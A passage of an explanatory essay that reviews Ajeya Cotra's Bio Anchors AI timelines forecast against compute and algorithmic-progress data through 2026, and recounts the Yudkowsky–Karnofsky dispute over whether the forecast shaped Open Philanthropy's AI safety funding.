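All three methods gave Kokotajlo about the same date. He took this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it is a weak reason because he chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters admitted they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about Cotra's anchors.

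They also estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75 percent, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. They thought the scenario had been right about coding but wrong to predict that China would merge its AI projects. In their new forecasts, they assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no delay from regulation or a deliberate slowdown.

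### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Davidson's feedback loop had been theoretical in 2023. In 2026 METR looked for it inside a leading AI company.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the growth rate since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

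METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up, which would mean AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The calculation also assumes that a point on the index represents as much progress now as it did in 2024, which nobody can check directly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge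 how much it should add to the published scores. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's speed-up comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not hold for more complex work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

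## How the report's numbers compare with what happened by 2026

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Scott Alexander examined why the date Cotra had forecast seemed by then to be about twenty years too late. AI had barely begun to speed up its own development, so that could not explain the gap. He concluded that she had been close on spending and hardware prices but badly wrong on algorithms. She expected them to improve by about 30 percent a year, but the measured figure was about 200 percent.

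Alexander took his measurements from John Crox, who compared Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's data in February 2025. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's report.

### The inputs one by one

All figures in the table are yearly multiples, so 3 means a tripling every year.

| Input | Alexander: forecast, then measured | Cotra's own inputs, 2020–2025 | Cotra's own inputs, after 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate |
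|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | Close | 4 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | Close | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Training compute | Measured: 3.6 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3, then 3.0 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2–1.4 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6, then 10.7 | 6.4–7.5 | 2.3–2.6 | 15 |

Alexander gives 3.6 as the forecast yearly growth factor for effective compute, which matches neither of the two periods in Cotra's report. Her inputs imply roughly sevenfold growth a year up to 2025, while she expected spending to rise very quickly, and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson's model and 12 for the measured trend. Growth was faster than forecast in all these comparisons, but over the years that had passed, Cotra's yearly figure was too low by a factor of about two, rather than three or more.

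Cotra expected spending growth to slow sharply after 2025, so her forecast for those later years could turn out to be much less accurate. It is too early to tell, since the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary dates from 2025.

Alexander also says Cotra and Davidson ignored the length of training runs. A company that owns its chips gets more computation from them by training for longer. But Cotra priced each run by the FLOP, so a longer run costs more in her model, and leaving out its length is not a separate mistake.

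Cotra's error on algorithmic progress came mostly from her evidence. She had halving times of 16 months for image classifiers and 13 months for programs that solve a standard set of optimisation problems, along with a 2013 study of six areas of computing, which Christiano summarised for her as 13 to 36 months. A threefold yearly gain means a halving time of 7.6 months, much shorter than any of these. She then lengthened the halving times from her evidence, partly because TAI might need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She expected many readers to want a different adjustment.

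David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's essay, pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had also found shorter halving times, between 25 days and six months, on other tasks, mostly harder ones that used transformers. These came from a few comparisons over short periods, so Cotra had some reason to prefer the seven-year record for image classifiers. But they suggested that halving times might be much shorter for the kind of system that mattered.

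### The billion-dollar training run

Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, but the available estimates of actual spending are lower. Crox cites an Epoch AI figure of about $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the final run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours on H100 chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that is a little over $60 million. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours on less powerful chips, or under $6 million at the same price.

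The most expensive of these runs cost less than half of what she forecast. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, 3.5-fold a year, costs rise from $400 million to $1 billion in about nine months. Being off by a year or less is a good result for a forecast that started from a $1 million run, especially since the superforecasters expected $35 million at the end of 2024.

The final training run was a smaller part of total spending than people had assumed. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, so the GPT-4.5 run would have been about 6 percent of that. In 2020 Shah found it hard to believe that any company would soon spend $10 billion on a project to produce one billion-dollar run. Companies did spend sums on that scale, but mostly on experiments, other models and serving customers.

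### Rerunning the crossing date

Alexander argues that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current opinion. The medium-horizon example can be used to test this. It requires 3×10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and a developer can afford 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025.

If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, it is about 1.2×10^32 FLOP by 2025, and the gap is 18 doublings instead of nearly 24. Higher spending narrows the gap by 0.5 doublings a year, better hardware by 0.4 and better algorithms by about 1.6. At the combined rate of about 2.5 doublings a year, the gap closes in a little over seven years.

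| Assumptions | Yearly growth of effective compute after 2025 | Median requirement becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates, no limits | 2.6-fold | Start of 2042 |
| Requirement halves every 16 months, no limits | 3.1-fold | Mid-2038 |
| Requirement falls threefold a year, no limits | 5.6-fold | Early 2032 |
| Same, with training compute growing fivefold a year | 15-fold | Late 2029 |
| Requirement falls threefold a year, Cotra's limits kept | 5.6-fold, then 1.9-fold from 2026 | 2043–2044 |

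The faster rate of threefold a year moves the date about ten years earlier, but only without Cotra's thousandfold limit on algorithmic progress. With that limit, the date does not move, because algorithms reach the limit in 2026 and the developer must then wait for cheaper chips and bigger budgets, as in the original calculation. Her short-horizon date of about 2036 hardly moves either, for the same reason.

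Alexander's explanation that a single parameter was wrong is therefore incomplete. Someone who had guessed the right rate in 2020 would also have had to raise the limit, which Cotra meant to cover all progress until 2100.

To keep training compute growing at the rate in the fivefold row until late 2029, a developer would have to raise spending on one run about 260-fold, from $400 million in 2025 to about $100 billion. Cotra did not expect spending to reach that amount until 2040.

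The measured rate of algorithmic progress is also much less certain than the scorecard suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of three- to fourfold progress a year. But Ho's revised interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, and Ho's personal best guess is tenfold. Without limits, 1.5-fold progress gives a crossing date in late 2040, only slightly earlier than Cotra's own date, while tenfold progress gives 2027.

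MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model's ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. If the medium-horizon requirement had fallen 60-fold every year from 2020, it would have been about 4×10^25 FLOP by 2025, less than a tenth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. That makes the catch-up rate a poor one to apply to TAI, because nobody has yet built a TAI system that developers could copy.

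### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Crox put newer figures into Davidson's takeoff model and got full automation of the economy in about 2030. Alexander attributes this result to Epoch AI's growth rates, but Crox made two changes, and the growth rates account for only about half of the difference.

The version Crox started from gave 2040 in its central scenario. Faster growth in training compute and algorithms brought that forward to late 2034. Crox then estimated that AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research and development. In Davidson's model, going from 1 percent automation to 100 percent requires six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox put the late-2024 systems at around 10^27 FLOP and so estimated that full automation would require about 2×10^32, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10^36.

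That change alone gives 2032, and the two together give late 2028. When Crox allowed for slower growth as training becomes more expensive, the scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035 and averaged 2030.

The lower requirement is the weaker of the two changes because it depends on a rough judgement about what 2024 systems could do. But it has an advantage over the anchors because other people can watch AI systems at work and dispute the 2.5 percent figure. The earliest scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, already looks wrong. In November, METR staff found that none of the AI tests models had designed for them were useful.

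### The replies to Alexander

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* defends the anchors by arguing that the high and low ones cancel out, leaving a plausible middle one with a horizon of hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong post published that February, replies that this doesn't justify the anchors. It imagines an economist whose forecast for next year has a sensible middle, but whose low end depends on the Second Coming and high end on the arrival of aliens, and argues that a prime minister who saw this would stop trusting the middle too.

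The reply is right that a reasonable average does not make the extremes reasonable. But the medium-horizon estimate does not use the evolution anchor's count of nematode brains, so that count could be absurd without affecting the estimate. The anchors also do not cancel as neatly as Alexander suggests. The medium-horizon median alone gives 2043 or 2044, while the full forecast passes 50 percent in 2052. The weights on the anchors also considerably affect the near-term probabilities.

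Alexander also thinks the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. He confuses task length with the training horizon, so his argument does not count against the anchor.

His claim that the choice of anchor matters less than the growth rate is better supported. Multiplying the requirement by 1,000 delays the date by about seven years at Cotra's 2.6-fold annual growth and by less than three at 10.7-fold.

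*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* also compares the report to a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies several guesses. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of four to five. The method fails when one guess is wildly wrong. An error in a growth rate is especially dangerous because it compounds. If an estimate assumes 1.4-fold yearly progress when the true rate is threefold, it is off by a factor of 43 after five years and more than three million after twenty.

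The two sides disagree most about test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses to reason before it answers. Alexander treats it as a minor change that Cotra's framework can absorb. The reply calls it exactly the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind, because it let developers improve models without the usual increase in training compute. The reply quotes estimates that GPT-5 used about 2.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

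If GPT-5 was a full generation ahead, better methods must have supplied the missing factor of 40 in about two and a half years. That is a four- to fivefold gain each year, only a little above the threefold rate. Cotra's framework can count this gain as algorithmic progress, so effective compute was still usable as a measure even with test-time compute. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a sudden jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. A forecast that assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress would have missed both the jump and the faster progress after it.

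A commenter on the reply defended Cotra on different grounds. The commenter argued that test-time compute had given developers about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon costs more than hiring people and so cannot replace larger training runs for long.

Yudkowsky answered Alexander in the comments on *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* by quoting his own 2021 essay. The essay had said that even a modest improvement within deep learning would invalidate the report's calculation if it made costs fall by more than half every two years. Costs did fall faster than that. The two largely agree on what happened, but Alexander attributes the error to a wrong parameter, while Yudkowsky attributes it to the method.

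### A starting point with no date

Schneider-Joseph raised a problem with Cotra's estimate of how inefficient the algorithms of 2020 were compared with the brain. Critics seldom mentioned this problem, though someone had identified it by 2022. Cotra estimated that the algorithms were worse by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one, but her central model used only ten times the brain's computation. Her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, as well as the energy efficiency of a computer chip.

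Most of these comparisons do not depend on the algorithms of any particular year. Someone making them in 2000 would have reached about the same requirement and attached it to the algorithms of 2000. If the requirement then halved every two years, it would have fallen a thousandfold by 2020. Cotra's method therefore gives two answers for 2020, a thousand times apart, depending on whether the forecaster makes the comparisons in 2000 or in 2020.

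Faster algorithmic progress makes the contradiction worse, and at threefold a year the two answers differ by a factor of more than three billion. The effect on the date is smaller. The crossing in the rerun moves from early 2032 to early 2029 if Cotra's comparisons describe the algorithms of 2015, and to 2035 if they describe those of 2025.

Alexander found the point interesting enough to repeat in *Open Thread 422*, where he asked whether everyone had missed it. He had first replied that Cotra also compared AI systems with animals by number of neurons. Those comparisons help because they involve the AI of a particular year, but they are impressions of which animal a program resembles and are unlikely to determine the starting point to within a factor of ten.

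### Whether a corrected model is a good model

Alexander finds it encouraging that one or two corrections produce a forecast that still looks sensible six years later. He leaves open whether this means the method was sound or Cotra was lucky.

Cotra's forecast of training compute is the best evidence for her method, since she made it before the data existed. It was very close for 2025, though partly because she overestimated spending and underestimated computation per dollar, and the two errors offset each other. The corrected model's date of about 2030 for transformative AI is much weaker evidence. Transformative AI has not arrived, so the date agrees only with what people now expect.

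More than one correction to the report can produce a date of about 2030. Crox and Alexander got it by assuming faster algorithmic progress. Several years earlier, Kokotajlo had got it by lowering the compute requirement to between 10^29 and 3×10^29 FLOP while keeping Cotra's slow algorithmic progress. Combining Kokotajlo's requirement with threefold algorithmic progress would have made TAI affordable during 2025, so at least one of the corrections is probably too large. Their agreement on 2030 doesn't show which.

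In the comments on Alexander's essay, Richard Ngo suggested another possibility: social pressure might have roughly determined the date Cotra would reach, and if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to compensate. Ngo was describing ordinary motivated reasoning and did not accuse her of deceit. As evidence, he noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she attributed the revision mostly to further thought and conversation.

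Alexander answered that Cotra had almost no choice of evidence on algorithms. Hernandez and Brown's shorter halving times weaken that defence, and so does her decision to lengthen the times she used. But neither shows that she was aiming for a particular date.

### Why the headline date is still open

Cotra's 2050 estimate for transformative AI cannot be judged yet. Her definition requires world economic growth to rise tenfold, to at least 20 percent a year, and most economists consider even 6 percent implausible this century. It also assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. If companies or governments limit its use, a transformative system could exist without producing that growth.

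A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum has defended her forecast on these grounds, saying that a median of about 2050 for this event is still reasonable and that their own median is around 2045. Someone could consistently hold this view and expect AI to do most office work by 2030, because factories, power stations and robots take time to build.

The anchors will become testable sooner than the report projected. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, so the absence of TAI counts slightly against that anchor, which had only 5 percent of the weight. Training runs could reach the short-horizon median of 10^31 around 2027. If several years then pass without TAI, the longer-horizon anchors will look more likely.

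The arrival of TAI by 2030 would be only weak evidence against the report's forecast. Cotra put the chance that TAI would be affordable by then at 8 percent in the report and raised it to 15 percent in 2022, so its arrival would favour the later forecast by only about two to one.

Forecasts made in 2026 still disagree by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different events.

| Forecast | Event | Median |
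|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Developers can afford to train TAI | 2050 |
| Forum commenter | TAI by Cotra's definition | About 2045 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Crox, 2025 | AI can do all economic tasks | About 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Automated Coder | About early 2028 |

The panel figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts gave an 80 percent chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that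 such a system exists. Assuming that happens, they gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it happens by 2065.

The expert median looks earlier than it is because it assumes the event will happen. If the event has an 80 percent chance of ever happening, and a 50 percent chance of coming by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40 percent. Cotra gave 46 or 47 percent for a different event.

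The same experts seem to have underestimated near-term progress. They gave even odds that an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, and the superforecasters gave even odds for 2028. By November 2026, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week with 50 percent success. In METR's earlier tests, the tasks models could complete with 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than those they could complete with 50 percent success. If that ratio still holds, the new models could complete tasks of roughly seven to ten hours with 80 percent success.

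The experts' long-range answers are also hard to reconcile. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Some may expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of the definition of AGI, or the wording of the questions may have affected their answers, as it did in the older surveys.

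Forecasters who concentrate on AI generally give earlier dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a small group of them. Everyone in the group who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, whereas nearly everyone who revised in 2025 had moved to a later one. FutureSearch (2026) describes the event as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures group, reports only slightly shorter timelines for the still narrower milestone of an Automated Coder.

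Kokotajlo had questioned Cotra's choice of event from the start. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he proposed using her framework to forecast AI's point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. That point could come years before any change in economic growth, and its date would matter more for planning safety work than the date of TAI.

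## The dispute over whether the report misled AI safety strategy, 2025 to 2026

Anyone who plans safety work around too late a date may miss that point altogether. In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of roughly this mistake. He had been criticising the organisation in private and wanted people who knew its history to correct his account before he wrote it up.

Yudkowsky charged that Open Philanthropy and effective altruism generally, especially its Oxford wing, had expected AI too late and put the chance of catastrophe too low. As examples, he cited Cotra's date of 2050 and a later report by Carlsmith, which put the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. He also argued that these beliefs came from bad reasoning, that they had controlled funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of better ones.

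Yudkowsky said Carlsmith had committed the "multiple stage fallacy", which means splitting an event into many steps and multiplying cautious probabilities until the result is small. Six steps at 60 percent each give an overall probability of about 5 percent, while six at 80 percent give about 26 percent, so a modest error at each step can produce a large error in the result.

He asked for evidence, strong or weak, that people who expected AI within 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10 percent, had decided where substantial money went. He would also count evidence that Open Philanthropy had used its reputation to promote such views, but not tolerance of dissent in conversation or forum posts by mid-level staff.

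Yudkowsky also refused to give credit for public statements that AI had a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. He compared them to a scene on a ship that has hit an iceberg, where one person is shouting for passengers to get to the lifeboats and another, in a much more expensive suit, announces a 10 percent chance of sinking within the week. Open Philanthropy had planned around the 2036 figure since 2016, so Yudkowsky had dismissed the main evidence for the defence before anyone replied.

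Yudkowsky counted only opinions from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He told a commenter that ChatGPT had changed which opinions lowered people's status. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had settled on whatever beliefs got the best overall reaction from the people it cared about, so what its staff believed after the public mood changed could not be used to test his theory. The cut-off makes sense for that purpose, but it means that much of the evidence comes from memory, because few people had written down their private forecasts by then.

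### Whether the forecast was wrong

The commenter titotal replied to Yudkowsky that nobody can call these estimates bad yet, because neither general AI nor the catastrophe has happened.

Karnofsky conceded more. In 2021 he had given TAI about even odds by 2060, but he now told Yudkowsky that he put the odds above 50 percent by 2036, and even by about 2031. His median had shifted nearly 30 years earlier in four years, and he accepted that his old dates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. He added that very few people had contradicted him at the time with equally specific forecasts that now looked better. He said Kokotajlo had been more correct than he was in one of their earlier exchanges.

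Yudkowsky's own record is hard to score. One commenter pointed to an even-odds bet he made in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, around September 2028. The commenter read these as a median of 2028 to 2030 and guessed that Cotra's median for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone would have been about 2056. By this reckoning, Yudkowsky did better than Cotra only if such an AI arrives before 2037. The commenter gave that a 55 percent chance, which puts Yudkowsky slightly ahead.

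Both of his statements were partly jokes, as the commenter admitted. Yudkowsky answered that his real reply to Cotra was that nobody knew when AI would arrive, and that he had called her dates too late only because people pressed him to say which way they were wrong. The commenter thought this too convenient, arguing that someone who repeatedly calls believers in 2050 fools implies some confidence that AI will come much sooner.

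Using the report's forecast may have been reasonable even if the forecast was wrong. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, called Cotra's approach the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others anyone had tried. Another commenter asked whether it is a mistake to invest heavily in an argument that is crazy in absolute terms, even if it is the best available. The commenter argued that a detailed but improbable model is just one more unlikely hypothesis and should barely change the overall forecast.

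Shah agreed that it would usually be a mistake to adopt such an argument's probabilities directly, stop looking for other arguments, or do something that would be very harmful if the argument were somewhat off. But he argued that a person who starts with almost no information can learn a lot from a poor argument, and that a funder has to act on something, since doing nothing is also a choice.

How far each of them is right depends on what the reader already knew. By Shah's reasoning, a newcomer in 2020 could change their mind a great deal after reading Cotra's report. Open Philanthropy had been collecting expert opinions for at least four years, so it should have changed its views less.

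### Whether the forecast guided the money

Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports were representative of its view, and that grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, would depend on roughly that outlook. He did not say who told him this or when.

Shah partly agreed. He accepted that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and roughly a 10 percent chance of ruin, and he said he knew somewhat more than the public did. But he doubted that these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research, because people who fund or do such research almost always want to plan for short timelines and high risk, since their work can make more difference in those cases.

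Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made the same argument at greater length. Redwood received one of Open Philanthropy's largest AI grants in 2022. His impression was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work focused on scenarios with earlier dates and higher risks than the ones Yudkowsky named. Many staff believed in those dates and risks, while others thought them less likely but easier to do something about.

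Shlegeris was separating how probable a possibility is from how much it influences a decision. Suppose a funder considers only two cases, TAI by 2036 and TAI later, and a dollar spent now does more good in the first. The share of the expected benefit that comes from the early case is

p × k ÷ (p × k + 1 − p),

where p is the probability of TAI by 2036 and k is how many times more good a dollar does if TAI comes that early. Cotra's own p was about 15 percent in 2020.

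| How much more good a dollar does in the early case | Share of benefit if p is 15% | Share of benefit if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 15% | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 35% | 75% |
| 10 times as much | 64% | 91% |

If k is 10, a funder with Cotra's forecast should already choose grants mainly for the early case, and a much shorter timeline would change its choices fairly little, but if k is 3, which case matters most depends on the forecast. Nobody in the discussion estimated k, so the claim that timelines hardly affected grants depends on staff's intuition about its value.

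For documentary evidence, Shlegeris relied on Karnofsky's 2016 post, in which the 10 percent estimate was an important reason to prioritise AI risk. The post is good evidence that Open Philanthropy acted on the chance of TAI within 20 years. But it predates Cotra's report by four years, which suggests that her forecast neither started that policy nor ended it. Berger and Oehlsen recalled in 2025 that the 10 percent estimate had "felt very bold at the time". They also wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately funded many people who disagreed about the risks. Both statements are leaders' recollections of their own organisation.

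Yudkowsky did not cite what may be the best document for his side, Karnofsky's spending plan of January 2023. The plan assumed that Open Philanthropy would use up the relevant capital over 20 to 50 years. It dates from just after the cut-off and mentions no date for TAI, but it fits long timelines better than short ones. The forecast could have made the organisation spend too slowly even if it had almost no effect on the choice of grants.

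The evidence on risk counts more against Yudkowsky. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky wrote publicly that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent. He was co-chief executive at the time and had been overseeing the AI grants, so someone with power over funding was rejecting risk estimates as low as Carlsmith's. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he said he had held this view for most of the period in question. Shlegeris added that he had found Carlsmith's figure silly at the time. He thought most people working on these grants also believed the risk was higher, but he was relying on memory for that.

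Yudkowsky did not think Shlegeris had answered him. He argued that whether Open Philanthropy deserves any credit depends on what people would have done without it. He believed that only ChatGPT had made people take the danger seriously, and that Open Philanthropy's influence after that was strongly harmful. He also thought that papers tend to do more harm than good when their funders mostly expect AI to be distant and survivable and pay for the work just in case. Shlegeris replied that the ship analogy omits Open Philanthropy's role as one of the main groups preparing for an early AI disaster. No one can check how AI safety would have developed without its largest funder.

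### Whether the funder's views discouraged other people

The charge holds beyond Open Philanthropy's own grants only if the organization's money or prestige changed what other people believed or were willing to say. Yudkowsky thought it had, both because people whose views suited the organization were more likely to get funding and because researchers knew without being told which conclusions were welcome.

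His main example was forecasting. He wrote that a funder could hire a group of superforecasters and receive a forecast that AI had a 1 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that year. But a commenter, assuming he meant the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, found in its report that the superforecasters had given at least 5 percent.

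The superforecasters' other answers also count against his theory. Their forecasts of spending on training runs were far below Cotra's, and forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have given figures closer to hers.

Yudkowsky suggested that an institution can also signal what kind of disagreement it wants. He cited the organisation's 2023 essay contest, in which he said all the prize money went to arguments for later dates or lower risk. A commenter answered that one could just as easily claim the opposite, that a funder wants forecasters to be more extreme than itself so that its own views look moderate. If agreeing and disagreeing with the funder both count as evidence of its influence, no set of forecasts can test the theory.

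The same commenter offered a simpler explanation, that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress in the 2020s. The commenter also cited forecasts commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, which were far too low as well and which the commenter did not think Open Philanthropy had funded. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had paid for them through a forecasting company. That makes them a less independent check, though he added that some very good forecasters who specialised in AI had also been surprised.

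Shah's memory conflicts with Yudkowsky's. When Shah was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, he asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for their view on a question. The staff member refused to answer because they did not want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that his group was too opinionated to be swayed. Both accounts could be true, since they involve different staff and perhaps different years. In this exchange, only Yudkowsky gave a first-hand account of a grant seeker learning which premises would count, and he said he responded by giving up on Open Philanthropy, not by conforming.

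Shah thought some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, more because of its reputation for careful thinking than because of its money. He saw the same deference to Yudkowsky among Yudkowsky's followers, and guessed that both groups underestimated how much they deferred. If reputation was the cause, refusing to tell grantees what staff believed would not have reduced the deference much, because the reports were public.

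Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in effective altruism, had seen the reports as honest attempts to work out the truth where others could criticise the reasoning. He accepted that the writers' jobs at a big funder confused matters, but he thought this was minor compared with the benefit of having the discussion at all. Yudkowsky did not dispute that the writers were earnest, but he complained that they had not realised that it was hard to keep their beliefs free from the influence of funders and friends.

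Deferring to a 2050 median would have delayed the plans of people who already expected AI in ten years and sped up the plans of people who expected it in a hundred. One commenter defended the report on these grounds, despite considering people with risk estimates of only about 10 percent "biased beyond hope". Many people in effective altruism had longer timelines than Cotra in 2020, and the commenter recalled her arguing against putting much probability on AI arriving after 2100, a position some of them did not find obvious. Her footnotes also mentioned respected advisers who expected AI sooner, and within two years she moved her own date ten years earlier.

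Kokotajlo is the clearest example of someone who already leaned towards early dates and kept arguing for them after the report. A commenter recalled that in a 2022 talk arguing for ten-year timelines, Kokotajlo said he stood on Cotra's shoulders, and Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his work as building on hers. Another participant thought he was giving her too much credit, because his later models obviously did not build on the report. Both could be right, since the AI Futures Model dropped the anchors but kept the idea of effective compute rising to a required level. Kokotajlo knows best what influenced him, but his case cannot show how many other people the report reassured.

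Yudkowsky was unmoved, and said he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the report as obviously wrong but possibly useful to somebody later. He objected because the organisation had been guided by the estimate and had promoted it. Cotra did publish the report as a draft and warned that the numbers were still changing, but this was a much weaker caveat than calling it obviously wrong.

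A related suspicion was that Open Philanthropy had held back work that forecast earlier dates. Davidson's takeoff report came out about two months after ChatGPT, when short timelines had become more respectable. Shah thought a badly run organisation could not, in two months, have noticed the change in mood, adopted a new strategy, told its staff, revived a suppressed report and got it reviewed and approved. The engineer's memory of a working spreadsheet in December 2021 also counts against the suspicion. Anyone with the file could check that date, but most of the testimony is harder to confirm.

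In February 2026, Ngo suggested that social pressure had roughly fixed the date Cotra would forecast, a milder version of Yudkowsky's theory. Forum users were still linking to the December exchange in April and May. By then Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson had all left the organisation, which made it harder to say whose beliefs were in dispute.

### Whether shorter timelines would have led to better decisions

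Karnofsky disputed that a bad prediction implies a bad decision, telling Yudkowsky that he could easily think of people who had predicted something badly but decided well about it, or the reverse. He compared himself to a trader who cares a great deal about whether to buy a share and how to hedge against unwanted risks, but puts much less work into a full probability distribution for its price. He had likewise tried to put only as much effort into estimating when TAI would arrive as good decisions required. He considered his estimate of a 10 to 50 percent chance of TAI by 2036 precise enough to justify urgent action.

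Karnofsky also thought Open Philanthropy would often have done worse by following the people with the shortest timelines. Many of them wanted it to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. Some also treated granting more money as a goal in itself, and wanted generous funding for anything that could plausibly absorb it. Karnofsky said he would not want more of that attitude even if general AI were a year away.

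These examples show that some people with better timeline forecasts gave advice Karnofsky still considers bad, but not that better forecasts would have made Open Philanthropy's own decisions worse. People who expect short timelines need not neglect policy, and might favour it if research would take too long to pay off. A funder can also spend faster without funding everything. Karnofsky was recalling what others had urged him to do. He accepted that Open Philanthropy might have made bad decisions and thought critics should identify them directly.

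Yudkowsky thought humanity's prospects had started at "Dead" and stayed there through everything that MIRI or Open Philanthropy tried. He still considered Open Philanthropy's mistakes consequential enough to ask about. If he is right about humanity's prospects, forecasting an earlier date would have improved Open Philanthropy's reasoning but would not have saved anyone.

The trader comparison works best for choices that make sense across a wide range of dates. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises finding such choices and talking less about dates. A commenter there agreed that people plan too much around a median year, but thought narrower forecasts would still be incredibly useful. *The practical value of flawed models* expresses doubt that plans robust to extreme uncertainty exist in AI governance, or that they would be much good if they did. If that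 doubt is justified, Karnofsky's defence is weaker for policy than for technical research, where Shah also thought dates mattered little.

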